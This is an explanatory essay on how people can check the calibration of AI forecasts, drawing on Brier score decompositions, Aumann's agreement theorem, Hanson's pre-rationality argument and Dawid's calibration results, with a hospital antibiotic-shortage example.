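# Whether calibration checks on AI systems need a prior shared with their human overseers

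## What a calibration check compares

People act on probabilities from AI systems, such as the chance that a patient has a disease, a borrower will default, or a war will start before the end of the year. A calibration check tests whether people can rely on these probabilities as stated. The overseer is the person or group who makes that judgment.

Suppose a hospital's supply manager asks a language model how likely a certain antibiotic is to run short next winter. The model says 60%, but she would have said 10%. She would leave her orders alone at 10%, but at 60% she would buy three months of extra stock now and go without something else. She has to decide before winter whether to defer to the model. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) points out that such a decision is itself a judgment about probabilities.

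She can't simply dismiss the figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with consistently excellent records in forecasting tournaments, though the human forecasts date from 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found that ten professionals beat the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Neither result is about her antibiotic, though, and she still has a fifty-point gap to explain.

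### How 10% and 60% can come from the same evidence

A prior is the probability someone assigns before taking a given piece of evidence into account; the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a shortage S and a warning letter W from the manufacturer,

P(S given W) = P(W given S) × P(S) ÷ [P(W given S) × P(S) + P(W given no S) × P(no S)].

Suppose such letters precede 60% of shortages and also arrive in 20% of the cases where no shortage follows. In the manager's experience, 10 of 280 comparable drugs run short. Letters would arrive for 6 of those 10 and for 54 of the other 270, so 6 of the 60 letters would precede a shortage, and her posterior is 10%. Suppose a forecaster instead assumes that a third of such drugs run short. Of 300 drugs, 100 would run short, and letters would arrive for 60 of those and for 40 of the other 200. The forecaster's posterior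 is therefore 60 in 100, or 60%.

Neither forecaster has made an arithmetic mistake. The letter tripled the odds for both, from 1:27 to 1:9 for the manager and from 1:2 to 3:2 for the other, so their whole disagreement comes from the odds they held before it arrived.

The manager can't tell this from the 60% figure alone, though. The model may have had evidence she lacks, such as a report of a factory fire. To move her prior to 60%, that evidence would have to be about forty times more likely if a shortage is coming than if one isn't. So a surprising number from a model may reflect strong evidence or a strange prior, and these call for very different reactions.

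She can at least state her own prior if someone asks. A language model is a network of numerical weights that training has adjusted on a large body of text, and no line in it gives the share of drugs that run short. Its architecture, training method and data can still give it an implicit prior, meaning a set of starting assumptions that it behaves as if it had. Drugs that stay in stock rarely make the news, so a model trained mostly on news might well behave as if a third of all drugs ran short.

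Some theory supports the idea that a language model has a prior. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) interpret this as a Bayesian update, in which the model infers the hidden concept that the examples share and its earlier training supplies the prior over concepts. They tested this interpretation on a small synthetic dataset because the text that real models learn from is too messy. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a way to elicit such a prior. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a prediction, for instance about men's lifespans, used the answer to build the next question, and repeated this in 100 separate chains. If the model updates as a Bayesian would, the answers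 stop depending on where the chains began and settle on its prior. The method assumes that the model does update this way. A network that updates in some other way could also settle on a stable distribution, and "prior" would then be little more than a convenient name for a pattern in its answers.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Under the classic definition in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events they assign a 30% probability occur in the long run. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes a separate property, discrimination, which means consistently giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

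A system can be accurate but poorly calibrated. The experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* used an image classifier that sorted white blood cells into cancerous and healthy with about 94% accuracy. Its raw probabilities were far too close to 50% for a classifier that accurate, because its makers had trained it on human probability judgments. The researchers rescaled the output, which made the probabilities well calibrated without changing the accuracy.

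The Brier score takes in both virtues. It is the mean of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns exactly 0.25. It also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is p but states q should expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p.

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, and MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives an elementary proof. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. In a group where the forecaster stated f and a fraction h of the events happened, the average squared error is (f − h)² + h(1 − h). Averaged over all forecasts, the first part is the calibration term. The second part averages to b(1 − b) minus the average of (h − b)², where b is the fraction of all the events that happened,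 known as the base rate. So

Brier score = average of (f − h)² − average of (h − b)² + b(1 − b),

or calibration error, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. (Many papers call the calibration term "reliability" and the discrimination term "resolution".) The forecaster has no influence on the uncertainty term, which depends only on how evenly the outcomes fell.

In a small example, a model gives five drugs an 80% chance of running short, and three do. It gives another five a 20% chance, and one does. Four of the ten drugs run short, so the base rate is 0.4 and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The 80% forecasts are 0.2 above the observed rate of 60%, and the 20% forecasts match the observed rate exactly, so the calibration error is the average of 0.2² and 0, or 0.02. The observed rates of 60% and 20% each differ from the base rate by 0.2, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The score is 0.02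 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, which is also the average of the ten squared errors.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model as it stands | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| The model with 80% corrected to 60% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Always the base rate, 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always 50% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The table also illustrates the simplest reading of the split, from *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Calibration error is how much correcting the forecasts would improve the score (0.22 − 0.20), and discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base rate (0.24 − 0.20).

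The third row matters most for an overseer. A forecaster who answers 40%, the base rate, for every drug is perfectly calibrated. The manager can learn the base rate from these answers if she didn't already know it, but they don't help her choose which drug to stock. The overconfident model in the first row would be more useful to her, yet a report that gave only calibration would rank it below this forecaster.

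Ten forecasts are also far too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Even if 80% is exactly the right probability for each of five events, three or fewer of them will happen about 26% of the time.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) provides real data for the same split. It tested six language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket whose answers are now known. On questions that resolved after its training data ended, a Claude Opus model had a calibration error of 0.012, discrimination of 0.034 and uncertainty of 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. The model was quite well calibrated but achieved only about a sixth of the possible discrimination, and always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.215. These were older models that saw only the wording of each question and could not search, so the results are weak evidence about the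 best current systems.

### Calibration of what, on which questions

Calibration is a property of a forecaster on a particular set of questions, and for a language model, a check must also specify what counts as the forecaster. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with a probability that researchers read from the models' internal states. The internal reading had almost no calibration error and discriminated better, while the stated confidence was systematically too high. Whether an overseer finds the model calibrated therefore depends on which of these numbers she scores.

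The choice of questions is a harder problem. The forum essay *What is calibration?* argues that calibration is a relation among probabilities, the truth and some way of counting propositions, and that the choice of count can decide the result. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a number lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the questions are whether it is below 0.700, below 0.701, below 0.702 and so on, the right answer is about 70% each time, but almost certainly all of these claims will be true or all will be false. If the questions are whether each decimal digit is 6 or lower, the right answer is again 70%, and in the long run about 70% of the claims will be true. The forecaster therefore looks badly calibrated on the first list and well calibrated on the second, despite having the same knowledge of the same number.

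Real lists can behave like the bad one. The essay's example is a set of companies, each with a 5% chance of failing, where the most likely cause of any failure is a general downturn. Hardly any fail in most years, but many fail in a bad year, so one event can make a forecaster with sound probabilities look far too gloomy or far too confident. The essay suggests treating the downturn as a separate question, with a 4% chance of a downturn and a 70% chance that a company fails if it comes or 2.3% if it doesn't, which works out at about 5% overall.

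Scores also depend on the set of events. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09. Where it rains every other day, one who always says 50% scores 0.25. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across different sets of events. According to Merkle and Hartman, Murphy's split suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. They say there is no natural way to group the outcomes in a tournament that ranges from elections to epidemics, so they average over the possible groupings.

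A correction learned on one set of cases may therefore not fit another. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that rescaling models' probabilities separately for three sources of biological data produced gains that differed by source. Rescaling requires representative past outcomes from the same domain, which a new kind of laboratory test does not have. The correction may also be invalid under distribution shift, when the new cases differ in kind from the old ones.

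### Checking against outcomes and checking against beliefs

The checks described so far are outcome-based, meaning that someone waits to see what happened and then scores the probabilities. The manager can also do a quicker, belief-based check by comparing the model's 60% with her own 10%.

ForecastBench, the benchmark behind the parity result, originally scored forecasts on resolved market questions against the outcome (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Until a question resolved, it scored the forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, on the grounds that crowd forecasts move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches.

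If the manager's 10% is right, the model's expected Brier score is (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 higher, and therefore worse, than hers. A belief-based check is therefore her prediction of how the outcome-based check will come out. If events like this one happen 60% of the time, her expected score is 0.25 higher than the model's instead. The distance between the two forecasts is the same either way, so it can't show which of them is wrong. One winter won't settle it either, because both forecasts allow for a shortage and for no shortage. A shortage would give the model a score of 0.16 and the manager 0.81, while no shortage would give them 0.36 and 0.01.

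People use belief-based checks when they can't wait for the outcome. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and it gave a 7% chance. He wrote that ideally one would wait until 2040 to check. Instead, he asked a second AI forecaster, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but how much depends on whether the three reached their figures independently, and forecasters often don't. ForecastBench, for example, shows its participants the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that the benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% earns 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned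 70.9.

Humans and AI can also agree and both be wrong. Alexander (2026) recounts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters both put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year at 5%. AI then solved one. A single case proves little, since 5% events should happen one time in twenty, but he reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A belief-based check would have passed every one of those forecasts.

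Views differ on how much the manager should worry that the model may have started from a different prior. One view, based on the common prior assumption in economics, is that she should worry a great deal. The assumption holds that rational agents' beliefs all come from updating the same prior on different information, so if she and the model still disagree after sharing all their evidence, at least one of them has reasoned badly. A rival view is that outcomes make a shared prior unnecessary, because she can score the model on enough resolved questions and use its probabilities if they match the outcomes, whatever prior it started from. Others accept this for shortages next winter but not for claims like the one about 2040, where a different prior can mislead her and no outcome will arrive in time to reveal the error.

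These views differ on whether the fifty-point gap is evidence of a fault in the model or of a gap in the manager's own knowledge. They also differ on whether a long record of good scores proves that a forecaster knows anything about drugs, given that some tests can be passed without knowledge, and on whether a record earned in ordinary winters still counts in a pandemic. The hardest disagreement concerns claims about the far future, where the manager has no outcomes yet to score either the model's number or her own against.

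## Must rational agents share a prior?

Under the common prior assumption, if the manager and the AI system still disagreed after sharing all their evidence, the manager could treat the disagreement as a sign of error. But if rational agents may start from different priors, the disagreement could remain even if both reasoned perfectly.

### Harsanyi's doctrine and Aumann's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi held that people's probabilities should differ only when their information differs. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, sums up this "Harsanyi doctrine" as the position that everyone assigns the same probabilities before they have any information. The argument for it is that if two people have the same evidence but assign different probabilities, something other than evidence explains the difference, and it is hard to see why that should affect either person's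 probabilities. For example, a hospital would not accept someone's general tendency to expect drug shortages as a reason to buy three months of stock.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people must know the two posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end. But the two need not have the same evidence, or even tell each other what their evidence is.

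Aumann's example has four equally likely states. In a drug-shortage version, the drug runs short in states 1 and 4. The manager's sources reveal only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. A wholesaler's sources reveal only whether the state is 4.

| State | Shortage? | States the manager can't rule out | Her probability | States the wholesaler can't rule out | His probability |
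|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | no | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | no | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | yes | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

If the true state is 1, her probability is 1/2 and his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. They still disagree, though neither has made a mistake, because his probability is not common knowledge. He can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 she would think state 4 possible, where his probability would be 1. So he can't be sure that she knows his probability.

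Now he says "one third" aloud, which rules out state 4. Her probability stays at 1/2, but in state 3 it would have dropped to 0. So when she repeats "one half", he can rule out state 3 too. That leaves him with states 1 and 2, and his probability rises to 1/2.

The general proof starts with the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between them. This set divides exactly into groups of states that she can't tell apart, and also into groups that he can't tell apart. If her probability of a shortage is common knowledge, it has the same value, a, in each of her groups. The probability of a shortage over the whole set is an average over those groups, so it is also a. The same reasoning applied to his groups gives his number, b. One prior assigns one probability to a shortage over that set, so a = b. This last step needs the shared prior, because with two priors a and b could be any two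 numbers. *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey by Bonanno and Nehring (1997) that shares Aumann's title, gives the proof in this form.

Bonanno and Nehring also retell a story about two detectives who trained at the same police school. They investigate the same murder separately, and on the last night they tell each other whom they plan to arrest but don't share any clues. They arrest the same person. The school represents the shared prior, since the same clues would have led either detective to the same suspect.

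Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson on why this should bother people who disagree. They argue that a person's opinion summarises everything that person knows, so anyone who learns the opinion has in effect learned what matters in the evidence behind it. If the manager thought of the model's 60% that way, she could hardly keep her own estimate at 10%.

However, this kind of agreement does not necessarily bring anyone closer to the truth. In the survey's main example, two scientists each start by assigning a 75% probability to a false hypothesis. Their separate experiments take one to 86% and the other to 71%. They exchange numbers, each rules out a possibility, and they move to 78% and 88% respectively. After one more exchange, both are at 78%. Although neither made an error in reasoning, both are further from the truth than they were at 75%.

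### How much talk agreement takes

Perhaps people disagree simply because the conversation the theorem imagines would take too long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson began with that conjecture and ended up proving something close to the opposite. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, considers two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their current estimates. They come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

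1/(δε²)

messages. The amount that each of them knows does not appear in the formula. For a 75% chance of coming within 25 points, 64 messages are enough.

The proof tracks the average square of the agents' estimates. As long as the estimates are more than ε apart with probability above δ, each message raises that average by more than δε², and the average can never exceed 1. For a yes-or-no event, this means each message lowers the next speaker's expected Brier score under the shared prior. Since that score can't fall below zero, the estimates must eventually come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ.

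If the manager and the model shared a prior and both updated properly, the chance that they would stay more than 40 points apart throughout a 125-message exchange is at most 5%. A disagreement that long would be decent evidence that at least one of the assumptions is false, but it would not show that anyone had reasoned badly, because the two might have started with different priors.

Aaronson points out that the theory's predictions look odd beside real arguments. If Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks 90%, then under the theory she should expect his new estimate to average 90%. Few people go into an argument expecting that. By the same rule, after telling the model 10%, the manager should expect its next answer to average 10%.

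Aaronson also gives a procedure for agents with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls it impractical. The probability in Aaronson's bound is also measured under the shared prior. If two agents agree with each other but not with the world, he writes, it seems difficult to prove anything, since the truth may lie among states that both consider extremely unlikely.

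If the length of the conversation isn't what prevents agreement, the most likely cause is a difference in priors. Aaronson describes a regress. If something such as a career or a kindergarten teacher first made two people's priors differ, then by assumption they had the same prior before it happened, so the later difference is really a difference in experience. The regress continues back to conception, when only their DNA could differ.

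### Hanson on the origins of priors

Hanson's argument starts from there. In a standard model everyone's prior is common knowledge, so no agent can ask why she received this prior and not some other. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, adds an imaginary earlier stage at which a "pre-agent" does not yet know which priors nature will hand out. Her pre-prior, q, assigns probabilities to combinations of a state of the world and a list of priors, one for each agent. Different agents may have different pre-priors. Hanson requires only that an agent's own prior and pre-prior fit together:

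q(E, given that the agents receive priors p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

Under Hanson's pre-rationality condition, agent i's prior should be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on which prior each agent received.

Suppose the manager has a sister in the same job. They have read the same records, but the manager's prior for a shortage is 4% and her sister's is 33%, and the whole difference comes from a gene for pessimism. Applied to the world as it is, the condition says

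q(shortage, given that I get 4% and she gets 33%) = 4%.

Applied to a world in which the genes fell the other way, it says

q(shortage, given that I get 33% and she gets 4%) = 33%.

So the manager has to believe that shortages are about eight times as likely in worlds where she, and not her sister, inherited the gene. But she knows that each sibling had the same chance of inheriting it, and that which one did has nothing to do with antibiotic factories. A shortage should therefore be equally likely in both worlds, which is inconsistent with probabilities of 4% and 33%. She must give up either pre-rationality, her beliefs about genetics, or the difference between the priors, and Hanson thinks she should give up the difference.

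The condition also implies that once the manager takes her own prior into account, nobody else's prior gives her any further information about shortages. She must believe that her prior tracks the truth, and that her sister's does so only as far as it varies with her own. Her sister must believe the reverse. Hanson's example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must think that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only where a smaller universe really was more likely, and that his colleague's prior has no such connection of its own. The ordinary explanations of how people come to differ support neither belief. Hanson concludes that agents who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

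I think most readers would agree that this is a better argument than the bare doctrine, because it requires only that one person's beliefs be consistent with each other and with what she knows about her origins.

 

Most replies came from an online forum. The essay *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* reviews a dispute between Hanson and Wei Dai, who had written two posts about the paper. Wei Dai imagines a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to believe that later coins are more likely to land heads in worlds where the programmer's toss gave it the higher number. That belief would be absurd, yet the robot breaks no law of probability by keeping its prior. Wei Dai takes this to show that pre-rationality tacitly requires believing that one's creator was rational.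 Hanson answered that he didn't see the connection, and that the point was to take account of the information in how you were made.

The essay supports Hanson's intuition that something seems wrong with a robot that knows a coin toss fixed its opinion and holds the opinion anyway. Wei Dai also complained that the condition doesn't tell the robot how to repair itself, which the essay treats as a fair point. Hanson replied that a method for becoming rational from any starting point is too much to ask of someone who is proposing one new constraint. The essay also objects that real agents have no pre-priors, so it is unclear why a rule about pre-priors should bind them, and this objection seems harder to answer. Finally, the essay reports the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's opposing view that every justification has to stop somewhere, so a bias in the process that produced a prior is not enough reason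 to abandon it.

### What the critics dispute

Standard decision theory derives both a utility function and a set of probabilities for each individual. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are. The obvious reply is that a forecast, unlike a taste for coffee, can be mistaken. The forum essay reports a similar intuition that two people who find their beliefs differ only because of genetic chance might reasonably average those beliefs, but that averaging their values seems much less reasonable. However, the possibility of a mistaken forecast does not make any one prior the right starting point.

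Morris also uses Aumann's theorem to argue against common priors, in a passage quoted in Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. Common priors would make public disagreement impossible, yet apparently rational people disagree in public all the time. Financial markets raise the same difficulty. With a common prior, two risk-neutral traders can never have common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet, because each trader's willingness to bet is evidence against the other's side. Hellman cites the complaint that private information alone therefore can't explain large stock exchanges. A defender of common priors can always reply that the traders are irrational, but that would mean very few people are rational.

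Faruk Gul's objection is more radical. His *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023), a reprint of a 1998 article, distinguishes two readings of the model. On the first, the states are only a notation for people's beliefs about the world and each other, so the prior stage is meaningless. On the second, people really did hold the prior at some earlier time, which Gul calls a distinctively non-Bayesian reading. Hellman similarly objects that there was never a first moment when everyone had the same information, since people have different experiences from birth. Aumann replied, as Lederman quotes him, that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only", which restates Harsanyi's doctrine without explaining what the prior stage is.

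Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, offer a better answer, using an example of Gul's. Ann knows whether it is raining. Bob doesn't, and puts the chance at either 40% or 50%. Whether or not it is raining, Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to hold either estimate, and all of this is common knowledge. No common prior fits these beliefs, because Ann's even split would make the probability of rain the same whether Bob's estimate is 40% or 50%, and it can't equal both.

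Now consider a ticket with these payments, scaled up from their figures:

| | Bob is at 40% | Bob is at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | $0 | $22 |
| No rain | $20 | $2 |

Ann values the ticket at $11 whatever the weather, and Bob values it at $12 whichever number he holds. Both valuations are common knowledge, so they have agreed to disagree about the ticket's value, although they have not agreed to disagree about the probability of any event. Bonanno and Nehring show that two people have a common prior in the basic sense if and only if they have no disagreement of this kind. The assumption can therefore be stated as a claim about the beliefs people hold now, without reference to an earlier stage. The result does not explain why rational people's beliefs should have that property.

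Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows that an outsider could detect little of this. Suppose an asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner gives the low value a probability of 2/3, a buyer gives it 1/3, and both know all of this. Lipman builds a common-prior model that imitates their beliefs. In a small version, one card is drawn from eight equally likely cards, L1 to L4 for the low value and H1 to H4 for the high one. The owner can tell only whether the card is in {L1, L2, H1}, {L3, L4, H2} or {H3, H4}. The buyer can tell only whether it is in {L1, H1, H2}, {L2, H3, H4} or {L3, L4}.

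If the card is L1, the owner's probability for the low value is 2/3 and the buyer's is 1/3, and each is certain of the other's number. The imitation fails only at the next level, because the owner is not certain that the buyer is certain of the owner's number. Adding cards can move the failure down any number of levels. Lipman proves that, in finite models, the only restriction a common prior places on any finite number of levels is that the agents must agree about which things have probability zero.

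So the manager could ask the model what it believes, what it thinks she believes, and so on for several rounds, and still not learn whether they share a prior. She would learn more by watching how the answers change. In the eight-card case, once the owner has announced 2/3 and the buyer 1/3, the owner moves to 1/2 and then the buyer does too. Two people with openly different priors would keep repeating 2/3 and 1/3.

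Lederman objects that Aumann's proof needs more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that they update by Bayes' rule, that they know what they know, and that they update only on truths. One of his counterexamples works like a die roll. Evens learns whether the roll is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, and always gives an even number a probability of 1/2. Odds learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. On a low roll, Odds has the same uniform prior as Evens but gives an even number a probability of 1/3. On a high roll, his prior would have given 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other number 1/9, so his answer would still be 1/3.

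Suppose the roll is 1. The two have the same prior and update correctly, and it is common knowledge that one says 1/2 and the other 1/3. They can disagree because it isn't common knowledge that their priors match. The manager is in a worse position than Evens because the model's prior is implicit, so she can't look it up, and she doesn't know whether the model updates by Bayes' rule. Even if her prior and the model's were the same, Aumann's theorem would not guarantee that they agree.

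Hellman extends Aumann's theorem to priors that are only nearly common. For any two agents, he picks one pair of priors that fits their beliefs. If those priors differ by ε in the probability they give an event, then posteriors that are common knowledge also differ by ε. Aumann's theorem is the case where ε is zero. A small difference in priors therefore leads to only a small disagreement. In the antibiotic case, though, the two priors give 10% and 60% after both sides have accounted for the manufacturer's letter, and Hellman's result doesn't settle which side should revise its view.

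Hellman also finds that common priors are extremely rare in most two-person models, whereas Lipman finds models with common priors arbitrarily close to any model whose agents agree about what is possible. Lipman counts two situations as close if beliefs match up to some high level, while Hellman measures closeness by holding the set of states fixed and varying the probabilities. Neither result bears on how often real people share a prior.

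### A person and a trained model

Hanson does not apply his argument to trained models, so what follows is an extension of it. The closest remark is a comment under the forum essay, which suggests that Hanson meant "species" as a limit beyond which the argument might fail, and that he might concede that it fails for aliens.

His argument works only if a swap of priors is equally likely whatever the truth is. Genetics makes this so for sisters, but no similar lottery could have given the manager the model's prior and the model hers. Suppose her prior came from watching 280 drugs, and the model's came from news stories, which rarely mention drugs that stay in stock. She can consistently believe that her number would have been higher if shortages were more common, and that the model's would have been near a third anyway. Unlike the astronomers, she has some grounds for this lopsided belief,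 so pre-rationality lets her stay at 10%.

The same reasoning can also count against her. The next drug might come from a single factory in a country she has never bought from. The model's text may cover decades of shortages there, while she bases her own number on one bad winter. Then the model's prior is more likely to have tracked the truth, and she should defer to it. In both cases she has to ask which number would have been different if the facts had been different.

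People can partly trace where a model's prior came from. Its developers know the architecture, the training method and much of the data, which is more than anyone knows about the origins of a hunch. They could also retrain the model on different text and see whether its implicit prior changed. This would be an experimental version of the earlier stage that Hanson imagines, but it would be expensive for a large model, and a hospital supply manager could not run it.

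The manager and the model would have no common starting point even without the 280 drugs and the news archive, which on a stricter reading of Hanson are differences in information and so not part of the prior. She would still have an inherited way of learning from experience, and the model would still have its architecture, training procedure and random initial weights. Aaronson's regress depends on both parties having once had the same prior, and these two never did. Their origins are partly connected, since people designed the model and wrote most of what it learned from, but they are much less symmetrical than those of sisters.

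Hanson's argument fits two training runs of the same model much better. If the runs differ only in their random initial weights, the source of their difference has nothing to do with antibiotics. If one run gives a probability of 60% and the other gives 30%, there is no reason to prefer either number, and averaging them would be reasonable.

Another commenter on the forum essay suggests a way to avoid the question of origins. The commenter argues that someone who learns she has a gene for optimism should adjust her estimates, unless she has already tested them against outcomes and found them well calibrated. In that case she has already corrected for the gene, so learning about it gives her no reason to change her estimates.

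## The case that outcomes can replace a shared prior

The commenter's point about the gene for optimism applies to any prior whose forecasts people have tested against outcomes. On this view, the manager should look up the drugs to which the model gave a 60% chance of shortage in earlier years and count how many ran short. She doesn't need to know which news stories shaped the model's assumptions.

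### Forecasters who can't doubt themselves

Much of the theory behind this view goes back to a theorem Dawid published in 1982. In his setting, a forecaster announces each evening the probability of rain the next day. He knows everything that has happened so far, including how his earlier forecasts turned out. He is also coherent, meaning that all his forecasts come from a single probability distribution, updated by Bayes' rule. An inspector chooses which days to check, using any rule she likes, provided she decides about each day before she knows whether it rained.

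Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain of passing. The forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that, as the number of checked days grows, the gap between his average forecast for those days and the share that are rainy will shrink to zero. For example, if the inspector checks only days with forecasts near 30%, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run.

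The proof treats the forecaster's errors like winnings in a fair game. Each day's error is the outcome, 1 for rain and 0 for dry, minus the forecast probability of rain. By the forecaster's own probabilities, tomorrow's error averages zero whatever has happened so far. Over a long series, the positive and negative errors cancel, and the average error shrinks toward zero.

Since this holds for any distribution, a coherent forecaster's confidence in his own calibration is no evidence that he is calibrated. In a comment on Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and expects perfect calibration, but he will probably be proved wrong within days.

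Dawid saw a deeper difficulty, which is that a forecaster cannot coherently correct his forecasts for a poor record. Suppose he names a temperature each evening that he thinks tomorrow's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and over many days 80% of the maximums exceed it. Anyone watching would tell him to name higher temperatures. But he had already taken the whole record into account when he chose tonight's figure, and he still thinks the chance is 50%. By his own probabilities the past results were like tosses of a fair coin, so the 80% was an unlikely accident and gives him no reason to adjust. If he adjusts anyway, he gives one event two different probabilities on the same information, which is incoherent.

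So a coherent forecaster can't doubt his own calibration, however bad his record gets. Dawid found this hard to accept, because it seems irrational to give probability zero to something that could easily happen. He wondered whether some distribution might allow in advance for every way it could turn out miscalibrated, and Oakes (1985) showed that none does. Kadane was less worried, pointing out that no finite run of days can contradict a claim about the infinite long run, and that a forecaster who had worked out beforehand how to respond to every possible history would have no reason to change his plan.

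The most useful remark for the manager comes near the end of the article, where Dawid thought the dilemma would be harmless if the forecaster were "a constructed statistical system", such as a program for medical diagnosis. Nobody regards such a program as infallible. People use it while it seems to work, and they modify or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with what happens. Its users can therefore allow for the possibility that it is wrong, even though the program has no way to do this itself. Dawid added that nothing guarantees the modified forecasts will be any better.

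The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without this feedback a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under special conditions. A language model gets no such feedback when it answers a thousand questions with fixed weights and is shown none of the outcomes in between. If a single factory closure caused many of the shortages, the model's errors could all be in the same direction, and even a perfectly coherent model should assign some probability to this.

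### How different priors wash out

An overseer can correct a forecaster, but if both keep learning from the same outcomes, their predictions may converge without correction. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two agents with different priors will come to make the same predictions as they see more of the same evidence, provided that neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. This convergence is called merging. Bayesians use such results to answer the complaint that their probabilities are merely subjective. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2018) summarises their answer as the claim that initial subjectivity is "of mere transient significance".

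The condition defines exactly what it means for the manager and the model to share enough of a prior. They can disagree by any amount about how likely events are, as long as each gives some probability to every event the other considers possible. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this as agreement on "what events are possible". Lipman found that a common prior places only one restriction on any finite number of levels of belief, and that restriction is close to this condition.

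QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, proves the theorem by tracking the ratio of the probabilities the two agents gave to everything observed so far. Under the condition, this ratio settles at a positive number. After that, new observations barely change it, so both agents must be predicting them about equally well.

An example with Beta priors shows how fast this can go. A Beta(a, b) prior for an unknown success rate works as if the forecaster had already seen a successes and b failures. After k successes in n real trials, the forecast for the next trial is

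(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n).

Let one forecaster start from Beta(20,20) and the other from Beta(1,9).

| Trials seen by both | Forecast from Beta(20,20) | Forecast from Beta(1,9) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 5 successes in 10 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 500 successes in 1,000 | 50% | 49.6% | 0.4 points |
| 100 successes in 1,000 | 11.5% | 10% | 1.5 points |

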